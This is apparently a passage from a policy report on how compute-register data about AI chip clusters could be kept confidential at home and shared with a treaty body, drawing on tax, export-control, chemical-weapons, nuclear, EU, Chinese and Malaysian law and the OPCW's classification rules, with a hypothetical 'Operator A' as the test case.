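| Critical Infrastructure Information Act | Officials and contractors working on infrastructure security | Civil lawsuits and unrelated regulation, but not criminal investigation | The company, in writing; for other regulatory uses, the programme manager must also agree | 1 year in prison, a fine, or both, and loss of the job |
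| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Officials acting under the Act; unclear for other departments | Publication and disclosure, but no particular use within government | The President | 1 year in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both |
| Trade Secrets Act | Employees whose work gives them access | Disclosure that no law authorizes, but no particular use | Congress, or an agency through a valid regulation | 1 year in prison, a fine, or both, and loss of the job |

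The column before the penalties is a better guide to the strength of each law than the penalties themselves. The threat of prison deters employees from leaking files, but it doesn't deter a government from changing its policy, because officials who follow a lawful new policy commit no crime.

### The reporting rule that Washington proposed in 2024

The United States came close to running a compute register under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Act to demand reports on the most powerful AI models and computing clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

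A company would have had to notify the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to do so within six months. The same duty would have applied to clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and links faster than 300 gigabits per second. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Questions about models would have covered cybersecurity, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the results of safety tests. For clusters, Biden's order required reports on their existence, location and total computing power.

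The threshold was far higher than the 16 H100s in the MIRI draft treaty. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a low-precision format, so a cluster would have needed about 50,000 of them to reach it. Operator A's largest site has 40,000, so it would have fallen short. Its three sites together would have qualified only if fast enough links had joined them into one cluster. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report.

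The bureau acknowledged that the answers would be sensitive and asked for comments on how to collect and store them securely, and on the thresholds and the quarterly schedule. Opponents of this use of the Defense Production Act argued that Congress had written it to secure supplies for national defence, not to supervise a commercial industry continuously.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have received the report on Operator A's cluster, also runs US export controls. It licenses chip exports and investigates smuggling, and it could have used the report for that work without disclosing it to another agency. Section 705(d) would therefore have done little for a company worried about an export investigation, even if the bureau had stored the data securely and never shown it to outsiders.

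President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued a final rule. But Commerce had already used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report safety-test results and other information, according to a White House announcement in January 2024. Revoking the order removed the basis for new demands but did not erase the information the department already held.

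### Finland's register

Finland is considering a broader register with a different purpose. On 29 October 2026 its government sent Parliament bill HE 282/2026, which covers data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 0.5 megawatts. According to *Finland Proposes New Data Center Register* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Hannes Snellman, buildings in one project, including known expansions, would count together toward this threshold. All three of Operator A's sites would easily qualify.

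The National Emergency Supply Agency would keep the register. Legal 500's *Data Centre Register Proposal* (2026) describes the information that operators would have to report:

- who owns and controls the data centre, where it is and what it is for
- its capacity, its timetable and a five-year forecast of its electricity demand
- electricity and water use, backup power and plans for waste heat
- the countries from which staff maintain or administer it remotely
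- any obligations to disclose information to countries outside the EU

The summaries of the bill mention neither chip counts nor serial numbers, though the capacity figure would allow a rough count.

Under the bill, the public would get quarterly summaries without confidential information, the first by 30 September 2027. But the agency could share details of individual facilities with designated public bodies and electricity grid operators that needed that information for their statutory tasks. This provision is a legal gateway, a rule that permits transfers a duty of confidentiality would otherwise forbid. A note on Mondaq about the September draft listed state, municipal and regional welfare authorities among the recipients.

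Some of this sharing is justified. A grid operator has to know about a 56-megawatt load years before it arrives, and its engineers cannot plan a connection from a national total. But "statutory tasks" is a loose limit, because other laws define those tasks. If Parliament gave municipalities a new power over data centres, they could ask for the register's data to exercise it, without any change to the register act.

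The bill would bar officials from using a notification to approve or stop a project, or to attach conditions to it. This reassures companies that the register would not become a permit system, but it is less clear whether it prevents a municipality from reading a notification and then refusing a building permit under planning law. The summary on Mondaq does not settle this, since it describes the September draft as ruling out decisions about a project on the basis of registration "in itself".

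New uses of the register's data are easy to foresee. According to dawn.fi's *Hallitus esittää datakeskusrekisterin perustamista* (2026), economic affairs minister Sakari Puisto said the data would help the government consider measures to manage data centres' effects on the power system and electricity prices. The government is also drafting a separate law that would require permits for foreign investors' data-centre projects, as Uusitalo reported in July in *Hallitus ajaa datakeskushankkeita valvottaviksi* (2026). Neither plan mentions using the register for permit decisions, but officials making those decisions would want to see its fields on ownership, control and remote administration.

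Parliament had not passed the bill as of Hannes Snellman's briefing of 1 December 2026. The act would take effect on 1 April 2027, and operators of existing sites would have until 30 June to report. Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Datakeskusten sääntelyä vaativa kansalaisaloite etenee eduskuntaan* notes that Finland holds its parliamentary election in April. The bill lapses if the current Parliament does not finish with it. If it passes, many of the first reports will probably reach the agency as a new government takes office.

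That government may face pressure to use the data in new ways. The same article describes a citizens' initiative that gathered the 50,000 signatures it needed to go before Parliament. The initiative calls for limits on data centres' connections to the grid and for a special charge on the industry. Officials could base such a charge on the electricity figures the register would hold.

### How US tax data reached immigration officials

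A recent American case shows how well a use limitation works when a government wants to get around it. Section 6103 of the US tax code makes tax returns confidential, even within government, and lists the exceptions. For decades the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) encouraged immigrants without legal status to pay tax and assured them that it kept their information private. Many filed returns with their current addresses.

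In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement to share such addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. Congress had not changed the law. The two departments relied on an old exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. Under this exception, the requesting agency must give the taxpayer's name and address, the years concerned, and why the information is relevant. Only officials working personally and directly on the investigation may receive the data. The exception does not cover civil deportation cases.

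Immigrant groups asked a federal court in Washington to block the agreement. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused in May 2025 because the agreement, as written, stayed within the exception. A federal appeals court upheld her refusal in February 2026.

The government fared worse in court over how it carried out the agreement. In the summer of 2025 ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS sent it about 47,000. In November, in a separate case, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the sharing, finding that it had probably broken the law, in part because ICE had not supplied proper addresses for the people it asked about. In February 2026 she put the number of violations at about 42,695. The same month, Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts ordered ICE not to use the data it had already received.

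These were early rulings, which higher courts could still revise. They show that the statute did not stop a new government from finding a new use for an old exception, but did impose conditions that a judge could compare with what officials had done. That comparison came three months after the addresses had left the IRS, and a court order could not erase anything officials had already learned from them.

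### Which legal forms would have resisted the change

The IRS's assurances to immigrants had no force beyond the statute behind them. Without that statute, they would have failed at once. An official's assurance to Operator A that the government would use its report only to study the electricity grid would likewise have no force beyond any statute behind it.

A statute offers little more protection if it lets the President lift the restriction. Until 1976 the President could open tax returns to other departments by executive order, and in 1973 President Nixon let the Department of Agriculture inspect farmers' returns. Congress wrote the current list of exceptions after the public learned during the Watergate scandal that Nixon's White House had tried to use the IRS against its enemies. Section 705(d) still leaves the decision to the President, so if a register had been built on it, the government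 could have disclosed the data by giving a defence reason.

Section 6103 did better because Congress had set the conditions itself, but its protection of names and addresses is weak. An agency needs a judge's order to obtain a taxpayer's filed return, but its own request can be enough for a name and address, because Congress treated these as less sensitive than income. The address was the most valuable item on the form to ICE. Someone drafting a compute register could easily make the same mistake and protect Operator A's customer list more carefully than its site locations, even though the locations are more useful to a saboteur.

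Companies and taxpayers also need a way to enforce the limits. People whose tax data the government wrongly discloses can sue it for at least $1,000 per disclosure. Operator A would have no comparable claim under the Trade Secrets Act. It could ask a court to review a planned release, but only if it knew of the plan, and it might never learn of a transfer between two departments.

CIPSEA would probably have stopped the transfer. It has no general exception for criminal investigations, and it requires the respondent's consent for each disclosure of identifiable data for a non-statistical use. A government that wanted the addresses would have had to publicly ask Congress to change the law. Congress made such a change in 1942, when the Second War Powers Act let the Commerce Department pass census records to other agencies for use in the war, although people and businesses had answered under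 a promise of confidentiality.

Even CIPSEA protects only the agency's copy of the data. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, demand a paper company's own file copies of its census returns. Congress protected such copies of census returns the following year. CIPSEA binds the collecting agency and its staff and agents, so a competition authority with its own legal powers could still ask Operator A directly for its chip counts.

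CIPSEA as a whole would not suit a register that had to support a treaty, because officials could not act on a true report of a forbidden cluster. A legislature could instead combine parts of it with the better parts of tax law. It could list the permitted uses, including enforcement of the limits on AI, and require a judge's order for any other. It could also hold each recipient to the same list, require the agency to tell the company about every transfer, and give the company a right to sue. Ministers could not then change the purpose on their own, though a later legislature could.

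The remaining protection is to hold less data, because a later government can rewrite the rules for whatever is on file but would have to ask Operator A for anything the register never held. The agency could leave customers' names out of the register unless officials have a specific use for them, and it could delete each chip's serial number once the chip has left service.

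## The legal basis for sending firm-level data abroad

The rules that keep Operator A's report from tax inspectors and journalists can also keep it from a treaty body. If a US agency had collected the company's chip counts under CIPSEA, the American statistics law, an official who knowingly sent them to inspectors in The Hague without the required consents would commit a felony, even if the government had promised the inspectors those counts. A government that wants to keep such reports confidential at home but let an international body verify them therefore needs a legal basis for the transfer before the first declaration is due.

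### Why a treaty does not open the file by itself

A treaty binds only states, so the other members can hold a government responsible for an undeclared 40,000-chip site but have no claim on Operator A.

A company's duty to report has to come from domestic law. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, explained this to officials applying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that the OPCW oversees. In some countries, a ratified treaty automatically becomes national law. In others, such as the United Kingdom, the legislature must first pass an act. Either way, each country has to decide which agency collects the reports, what format and deadline apply, and what the penalty is for not reporting. Tanzman and Kellman expected that too few firms would comply without a penalty.

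A legislature can also require less reporting than other members want. Under the U.S. Code, nobody in the United States has to report a mixture that contains less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical, the treaty's category for substances that industry often makes in bulk. If Congress exempted clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips from a compute register, American firms would not have to report most of the small clusters that the MIRI draft covers, and the United States could not declare them fully.

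Officials also need authority under domestic law to pass on a confidential report, and a promise to a foreign state does not always give them that authority. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty duty to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts, because the treaties did not have that effect by themselves and Congress had passed no act to give it to them. It also held that the President could not do so alone. Some treaties do take effect in US courts without a further act, but an official who relied on one to send Operator A's serial numbers abroad would be guessing how a judge would read it. Withholding the numbers would put the country in breach of the treaty, because under international law a state cannot use its own statutes as an excuse.

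### The American chemical weapons statute

Congress dealt with secrecy and transfer together in the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Section 6744 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code forbids agencies to release a company's confidential business information under FOIA. Current and former officials who wilfully disclose it, knowing that the section forbids this, face up to five years in prison. The same section orders the government to provide the information to the OPCW's staff (the Technical Secretariat) and to other member states, in accordance with the treaty and its annex on confidentiality. Officials therefore do not have to weigh a firm's interests against the treaty each time.

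A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code limits what firms have to supply. Their reports are meant to give the OPCW "the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work.

The statute also normally requires the government to give a company 30 days' notice and hear its objections before releasing its protected information in what the government considers the national interest. The government must then announce its decision at least 10 days before the release. This procedure does not apply to declarations. Chemical firms know from the statute that their reports will go to The Hague, but they receive no separate warning and have no chance to object.

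The difference is justified because a hearing for every firm could make the country miss the treaty's deadlines, and a firm with something to hide would always ask for one. Tanzman and Kellman likewise suggest that companies could appeal, possibly to a court, when a government plans to release information the companies have marked as confidential, as long as such protections do not hinder declarations.

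Companies bear the consequences when an international body passes their data to other states. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of confidential business information*, which applies section 6744, states that the OPCW may share some declared information with members that request it. The United States marks all the facility information it declares as "protected", the middle of three confidentiality classes, and recipients must respect that classification. But section 6744 does not require anyone to tell the firm which country asked. If a compute statute copied it, Operator A might never learn that a rival state had requested the address of its largest site.

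The section would also be a poor template without changes because it requires the government to give protected information to other federal agencies for the enforcement of "any other law". That provision is much broader than the exception ICE used to obtain taxpayers' addresses, and it would let almost every federal regulator obtain Operator A's report.

The other problem is that the regulations exclude advance notices of imports and exports of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, from the statute's protection for business information. Export-control rules and the ordinary FOIA exemptions cover those notices instead. A compute statute with the same exclusion would protect Operator A's inventory but leave the MIRI draft's advance notices of chip movements to weaker rules, even though a notice that 15,000 chips were on their way would be more useful to a thief than the inventory.

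### Nuclear declarations and the right to leave sites out

The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives the agency's inspectors more information and wider access than older safeguards agreements did. The United States signed its own version in 1998, and Congress passed an implementing act in 2006. According to findings in the U.S. Code, American participation is "completely voluntary" because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons.

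The nuclear act's confidentiality section in the U.S. Code is a single sentence that exempts from FOIA all information the government receives under the act or the Protocol. The chemical statute protects only confidential business information. The nuclear wording would suit a compute register better because officials would not have to argue over whether Operator A's addresses and the names of its owners count as commercial information.

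The act also restricts what the government may send. According to the text on govinfo, officials may not declare any Defense or Energy Department site that is "of direct national security significance" or give the IAEA classified information. The President must send Congress a list of the sites to be declared at least 60 days before the first declaration, and again before any revision that adds or removes a site. Each time, the President must certify that every agency with a security interest in a site has examined it.

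An exclusion of this kind would be much harder to accept in an AI treaty. Suppose the US military rents half of Operator A's 20,000-chip site. Washington could leave the whole site out of its declaration, and the other members would see 50,000 chips instead of 70,000. The IAEA's members can tolerate American omissions because everyone already knows the United States has nuclear weapons. In a treaty that limits AI training, American clusters would be among the main things China wanted to count, and each missing site would look like a possible violation. Under a narrower exclusion, Washington could hide the tenant and its work but would still declare the chips.

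The 60-day wait would also delay the reporting of new clusters. If the government sent updates only at the MIRI draft's 90-day deadlines, a cluster that opened 59 days before a deadline would miss it and first appear 149 days after opening, by which time a long training run could have finished.

### The British version

In the United Kingdom, the main provision is section 32 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which protects information about a particular business obtained under the act or the Convention. Disclosing it without the business's consent is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years, unless one of seven exceptions applies. The exception that provides the legal basis for sending data abroad permits disclosure "in connection with anything done for the purposes of the Convention". Others cover criminal investigations, the enforcement of import and export restrictions, and national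 security.

Subsection (5), which has no counterpart in the American section, allows a person to disclose information under one of these exceptions despite any other obligation to keep it secret. An official with Operator A's report would not have to check other statutes, or the terms on which the company supplied the report, for a conflicting duty.

The phrase "in connection with" could cover much more than the declaration itself, and the section gives firms no right to notice or a hearing. It also protects data only while the business continues, so if Operator A closed down, its customer list would lose protection even though the customers might still be running the same systems elsewhere. Other countries have chosen tighter wording. Tanzman and Kellman, for example, cite German legislation that allows authorities to use the data only for the purpose for which they received it.

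The British arrangement works as a routine. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes an office that contacts about 350 organizations a year, gathers their reports in a secure database and forwards the declarations through the OPCW's secure exchange for member states. The office met every international deadline in 2025. A compute register would put more strain on such an office, because chemical declarations are mostly annual, while the MIRI draft would require new figures every quarter.

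### What may leave the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, lets officials share firms' confidential information with foreign regulators but apparently not with a treaty body. Article 78, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that they obtain under the Act. Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and the member states share such information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU, if the exchange is necessary and complies with the relevant international and trade agreements. The two sides must also have confidentiality arrangements that guarantee adequate protection.

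A Malaysian regulator could qualify once it had signed such an arrangement. On a natural reading, an organization like the OPCW could not qualify, because it is not an authority of any country. Paragraph 4 preserves any existing rights officials have to exchange information across borders but creates no new ones.

The EU could close this gap without amending the Act by joining a treaty that clearly required declarations. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and its member states, and the Court of Justice ranks them above ordinary EU legislation. If only the member states joined the treaty, they would have a much weaker case for setting Article 78 aside.

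The AI Act would not allow officials to share everything a treaty body might want. Article 78 applies to information that officials obtain under the Act, so it would not give access to the European energy database, which has its own secrecy rule. Article 78 also requires officials to delete data they no longer need. They can delete their own copy of Operator A's report, but they would need the treaty body to promise to delete its copy.

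### What may leave China

China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. The same article requires those authorities to handle foreign requests according to Chinese law and China's treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. In serious cases, a company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan. It is unclear whether an international inspectorate counts as a law-enforcement body, so few operators would risk sending it data without approval.

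Stricter rules apply to "important data", which means data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it sends such data abroad. Since March 2024, this requirement has covered only data that an authority has identified as important, by notifying the company or publishing a list. A list of the country's large AI clusters would be an obvious candidate for designation as important data. If officials have classified information as a state secret, the Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, forbids anyone to send it abroad without the state's approval.

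These rules constrain companies far more than they constrain the government. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would collect the reports and submit the declaration, and the authorities that enforce the restrictions could approve the transfer. China has belonged to the OPCW since 1997 and declares its chemical plants, so its secrecy laws do not make declarations impossible.

China's data laws make some verification methods harder to use. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that report their own location. If one of Operator A's sites were in China and its chips sent signals straight to a foreign server, the company would be exporting data every day, and a regulator could stop it by classifying the signals as important data. Other treaty members also could not tell from the statutes which clusters Beijing would treat as secret. A treaty would have to state that neither China nor the United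 States may leave out a cluster because it is classified.

### Malaysia's register and its offer to Washington

Malaysia has begun to offer chip information to a foreign government before passing a law on how to collect it. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, Malaysia neither requires a licence to import AI chips nor makes data centres name their end users. Since July 2025 it has required permits for American AI chips that leave the country.

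On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the law would also require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) they import (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). The government also wants to know where each data centre is and who is behind it. Officials have approved 117 projects, of which 55 have begun operating. The bill should reach Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

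The reporting duty would apply only to GPUs under US export controls, and Malaysia does not decide which GPUs those are. Operator A's H100s would count today, but if Washington stopped restricting the H100, the company could stop reporting 70,000 chips. A treaty that counts all large clusters would need a duty that also covers chips outside US controls.

Customer contracts are a more immediate obstacle. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that companies which rent out only the building may not know who uses the computers inside. Such agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, but are less likely to allow those that a minister only requests. An operator that volunteers its customer list before the bill passes could therefore be sued for breach of contract, while a statutory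 duty to disclose would give it a defence. The government has told operators with advanced chips to follow the new US rules, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). That instruction would help an operator defend itself against customers' claims only if a Malaysian law gave it force.

Johari also said that if the US authorities wanted confirmation, "they can always check with the government for us to confirm". Tom's Hardware, in *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, took this as a willingness to tell American officials, on request, which facilities house particular GPUs.

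Answering a question about a register discloses less than handing the register over. If the US government asked whether a particular chip was at Operator A's largest site and Malaysia said yes, the US would learn where the chip was but nothing about the operator's customers. The answer is still firm-level data, though, so if the new law makes reports confidential, officials will need a legal gateway to give even a one-word reply. The US government could also reconstruct the register by asking enough questions.

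Confirmation also depends on what operators report. Tom's Hardware noted that Johari did not say whether they would have to report models and serial numbers. Without these, Malaysia could confirm that Operator A had declared 40,000 chips at a site, but not whether a particular chip was among them. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said on 30 November that it had used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips to a Shanghai data centre. It had originally delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer.

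The next day, Johari asked the United States to give Malaysia a list of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips, so that officials could enter them in a "public registry" and check whether the equipment later left the country. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reported that he had made a similar argument in Shenzhen in November, when he said that the US should tell Malaysia which companies intended to bring in GPUs.

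He had also urged Nvidia to share the names of its buyers and its checks on them. Nvidia could do so without a government gateway if its contracts and the law allowed it. Whether the US government could share this information depends on export-control law. Malaysia has little reason for optimism, given Singapore's experience. Singapore's authorities said in November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during a 2025 investigation into several companies, including the cloud firm Megaspeed.

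### What the American chip rule collects

The Bureau of Industry and Security now receives much of the information Malaysia wants. Under its interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send certain advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil (National Law Review, 2026). They do not need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments every month.

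Each report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and export-control category
- its computing performance, the quantity and the date

If Operator A were an American company and bought 15,000 H100s for a site in Malaysia, its supplier would report those details by the first business day of the following month. The supplier would not have to report serial numbers or power capacity. If Operator A were Malaysian, the supplier would have to apply for a licence, and the application would also identify the buyer.

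The rule also controls remote access to data centres' chips worldwide. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000 units, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. Operator A could exceed it by renting 8% of its smallest site to such companies.

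Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including whether the customers have owners in the restricted countries. If a foreign data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In practice Operator A would have to show part of its customer list to a private supplier or risk losing its next shipment. The US bureau has legal powers to demand the supplier's records. The US government can therefore obtain data about foreign sites without a gateway in the host country's law, because the company itself supplies the data to get chips.

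WilmerHale doubts that Congress has authorized all of this. The bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and a bill it supported to extend its powers has not become law. If a lawsuit succeeded, it would probably be against the controls on remote access. The monthly reports seem safer from legal challenge because they concern physical shipments, which the bureau clearly may regulate.

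### Whom Washington may tell

Section 4820(h) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code is the confidentiality clause for export-control information. It covers licence applications, required reports, evidence from investigations, and information that the government obtains or furnishes "in connection with any international agreement, treaty, or other obligation". Agencies must withhold this information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. The clause provides for Congress and its audit office to see it and for federal agencies to share it with each other, but does not mention foreign governments.

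The US government could argue that a confidential list for Malaysian customs officers is not a public disclosure, so the bar does not apply. The US Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* supports part of this argument, concluding that an earlier version of the clause barred release to the public but did not stop the Commerce Department from informing other federal agencies. The reference to information "furnished" under international agreements also suggests that Congress expected some information to go abroad. But other federal agencies must obey American secrecy laws, unlike a Malaysian ministry. Even if the bar did not apply, the Trade Secrets Act would still require separate legal authority for the transfer.

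A formal decision by the Secretary would be safer, and it would be essential if "public registry" means that anyone could read the names. Such a decision would also break with past practice. According to a court opinion on Justia, the Commerce Department used the earlier clause to withhold the identities of licence holders because it feared that the names, combined with other available information, could reveal competitively significant facts.

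Export filings also record these shipments, but the Code of Federal Regulations prohibits supplying them to "foreign governments for any purpose". However, the Secretary may make filings held by the Census Bureau available in the national interest.

Companies would have little say over the release of their data. Section 4820(h) does not require the Secretary to notify a firm or hear its objections first. The next section of the code exempts export-control decisions from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge a planned release. If the Secretary decided to disclose Malaysia Operator A's name, the company would need another ground to sue, such as a constitutional claim. The clause therefore lets the government share data quickly, but it is a poor basis for telling firms in advance who will see their reports.

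### Could an executive agreement replace a statute?

A US president can conclude an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. A political commitment, such as a joint statement after a summit, is not legally binding. Either would be quicker than legislation.

Existing powers might be enough for a limited exchange. The President could use the Defense Production Act to demand operators' reports and release them, and an executive agreement could set what the other side sends in return. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed presidents considerable discretion. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it upheld the suspension of private claims against Iran under the agreement that ended the hostage crisis, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements.

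Congress has passed laws specifically to authorize sharing companies' confidential data abroad. The tax code permits the IRS to give tax information to a foreign tax authority under a treaty or bilateral information-exchange agreement, but only as far as that agreement provides. A 1994 law lets US competition authorities share evidence with foreign counterparts under agreements that protect its confidentiality. Both laws let the executive branch choose the partners. Congress also passed an act for nuclear declarations, even though it called them completely voluntary.

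An executive agreement without such backing could not override CIPSEA, create a new crime for leaks by officials or impose reporting duties beyond those in existing statutes. The next president could also withdraw from it, but Operator A's addresses would remain in foreign files. A political commitment, such as a joint statement, is weaker still because it would not authorize officials to disclose anything. It can help only where the law already leaves officials free to act. For example, two regulators might use a non-binding memorandum as the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78 requires, if its guarantees were strong enough.

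Under a compute statute modelled on the tax code, Congress would specify the data that could be shared, the safeguards and the permitted uses. The President could still use executive agreements to add partners without returning to Congress each time.

### Clauses for a compute statute

The table shows how a legislature could adapt these laws, with Operator A as the test case. It assumes a treaty whose register has the same fields as the MIRI draft.

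| Clause | Law to adapt | What it would mean for Operator A |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to report, with penalties | US chemical weapons statute | The company must report the location, number, type, serial numbers and interconnects of its 70,000 chips |
| Secrecy for the whole register, including notices of chip movements | US Additional Protocol act | Addresses and incoming shipments have the same protection as commercial facts |
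| A gateway that names the recipients and the fields | US chemical weapons statute | The treaty body receives the chip data; customers, owners and expansion plans stay at home |
| Priority over other secrecy duties, including contracts | UK Chemical Weapons Act, section 32(5), extended to firms | Customers cannot sue the company for filing a required report |
| A security exclusion for tenants and workloads only | US Additional Protocol act, narrowed | The 20,000-chip site appears in the declaration, but its military tenant does not |
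| Notice of transfers to individual states | US chemical weapons statute, extended | The company learns which government received its entry |
| Adequate protection by the recipient | EU AI Act, Article 78 | Officials must check the recipient's safeguards before sending the addresses |

The last two clauses could conflict with the treaty. If Operator A learned that a rival state had asked for its entry, it might lobby its government to delay, so the notice should come during or after the transfer. A power to stop sending data to an insecure recipient would protect the company, but a government could misuse it to hide a cluster. The statute could allow suspensions only when the treaty permits them, such as after a confirmed leak.

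The duty to report also needs a territorial limit. If Operator A were an American company with its 10,000-chip site in Malaysia, the same chips could appear in both countries' declarations. Requiring the host country to declare the site would prevent double counting. The United States might still want to check Malaysia's figure against the company's own records, and each country would then need a legal gateway for sharing data with the other.

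## How the OPCW classifies confidential declarations

Once Operator A's report has passed through a legal gateway to the treaty body, its secrecy depends mostly on that body's own rules, because national secrecy laws have little force over a copy in an international organization's files. The OPCW has handled chemical firms' data under such rules since 1997. At the end of 2017 it had 192 member states, and its inspectors could visit 4,851 facilities that handled chemicals for permitted purposes, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018).

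The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the basic rules in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex). Under the Annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs and, with narrow exceptions, may not publish what it obtains. Staff must take as little confidential information as possible away from a site and, as far as verification allows, store it in a form that does not directly identify the facility. The Annex left the classification system to the member states, which adopted one in May 1997 as part of a Policy on Confidentiality. OPCW (2017) reproduces the policy with later amendments.

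### Two tests and three classes

Information can become confidential in two ways. The state that supplied it can designate it as confidential without giving a reason. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, can also classify it as confidential after judging that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the working of the treaty.

The OPCW's policy then grades confidential information by the damage its disclosure could do to a state, a company, a citizen, the treaty or the organization, and by the "particular or selective advantage" the information could give to whoever obtained it.

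These tests can give different results. A leak of Operator A's serial numbers might do the company little harm, but a smuggler could use them to give other chips a false identity. Whether a disclosure is "selective" also matters. If a government publishes the power capacity of every data centre, all competitors learn the same things about each other, whereas a leak of Operator A's figure alone helps only the rival who receives it.

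The policy has three confidentiality classes, each with its own damage criterion.

| Class | Effect of unauthorized disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would be prejudicial to the treaty's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a state, company, public body or citizen | Routine confidential letters between states and staff; less sensitive working papers; general reports on the results of verification |
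| Protected | May cause substantial damage to any of these | Unpublished technical information about plants and processes; general information about commercial transactions and costs; inspection plans and reports |
| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage to the treaty, or to any of those interests on grounds of national security or commercial secrecy | Chemical samples and their analysis; photographs and plans of a site; a detailed list of customers and the quantities sold to each |

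The policy gives national declarations as examples for all three classes, so the examples do not help a government decide how to mark one. It also does not define "prejudicial", "substantial" or "serious". But information belongs in the Protected class if disclosure *may* cause substantial damage, and in the Highly Protected class if disclosure *would* cause serious damage. A government that is unsure what a rival could do with a chip count can therefore defend marking it Protected more easily than Highly Protected.

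All three criteria mention only damage, so the advantage test has no thresholds. A government that wanted a high classification for serial numbers would probably have to argue that a smuggler's gain from their disclosure would damage the treaty.

The lowest class, Restricted, is broad enough to include information that is merely embarrassing. Local protests over a 56-megawatt load are arguably "prejudicial" to Operator A's interests, so its government could mark the load figure Restricted even if an American court would not treat it as commercial information.

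When the Director-General decides whether information is confidential, he must also consider what verification requires and the benefits of informing people about how the treaty works. A state that designates its own data may consider these factors but does not have to. British officials who receive a request for the same data usually must weigh the case for disclosing it.

### A class does not determine who reads the data

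A document's classification determines how people handle it, while separate rules determine who receives it. An early draft of the system combined the two. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) described the draft's four categories: information for the public, information for member states, information for the organization's staff, and information that could not leave the inspected site. Operator A could have told from such a label who would see its data.

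Under the system that the members adopted, a declaration in the top class, Highly Protected, still goes to every government entitled to receive it, though with stricter handling. Operator A could not rely on that classification to keep its chip counts in The Hague.

### Who chooses the class

The state that supplies information (the "originating state") chooses how to classify it. If the state sends unlabelled information that appears confidential, the Director-General applies a provisional class and must then promptly consult the state about whether to keep, change or remove it.

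When OPCW staff write a document, the author proposes its class and the Director-General or a delegate makes the final decision. The class must normally be at least as high as that of the most sensitive source. An analyst who copied Operator A's chip count from a Protected declaration into a memo would have to mark the memo Protected. If she combined it with other operators' figures to rank all the sites in a country, the memo might need a higher class than any of its sources, because under the policy a synthesis can be more sensitive than its parts.

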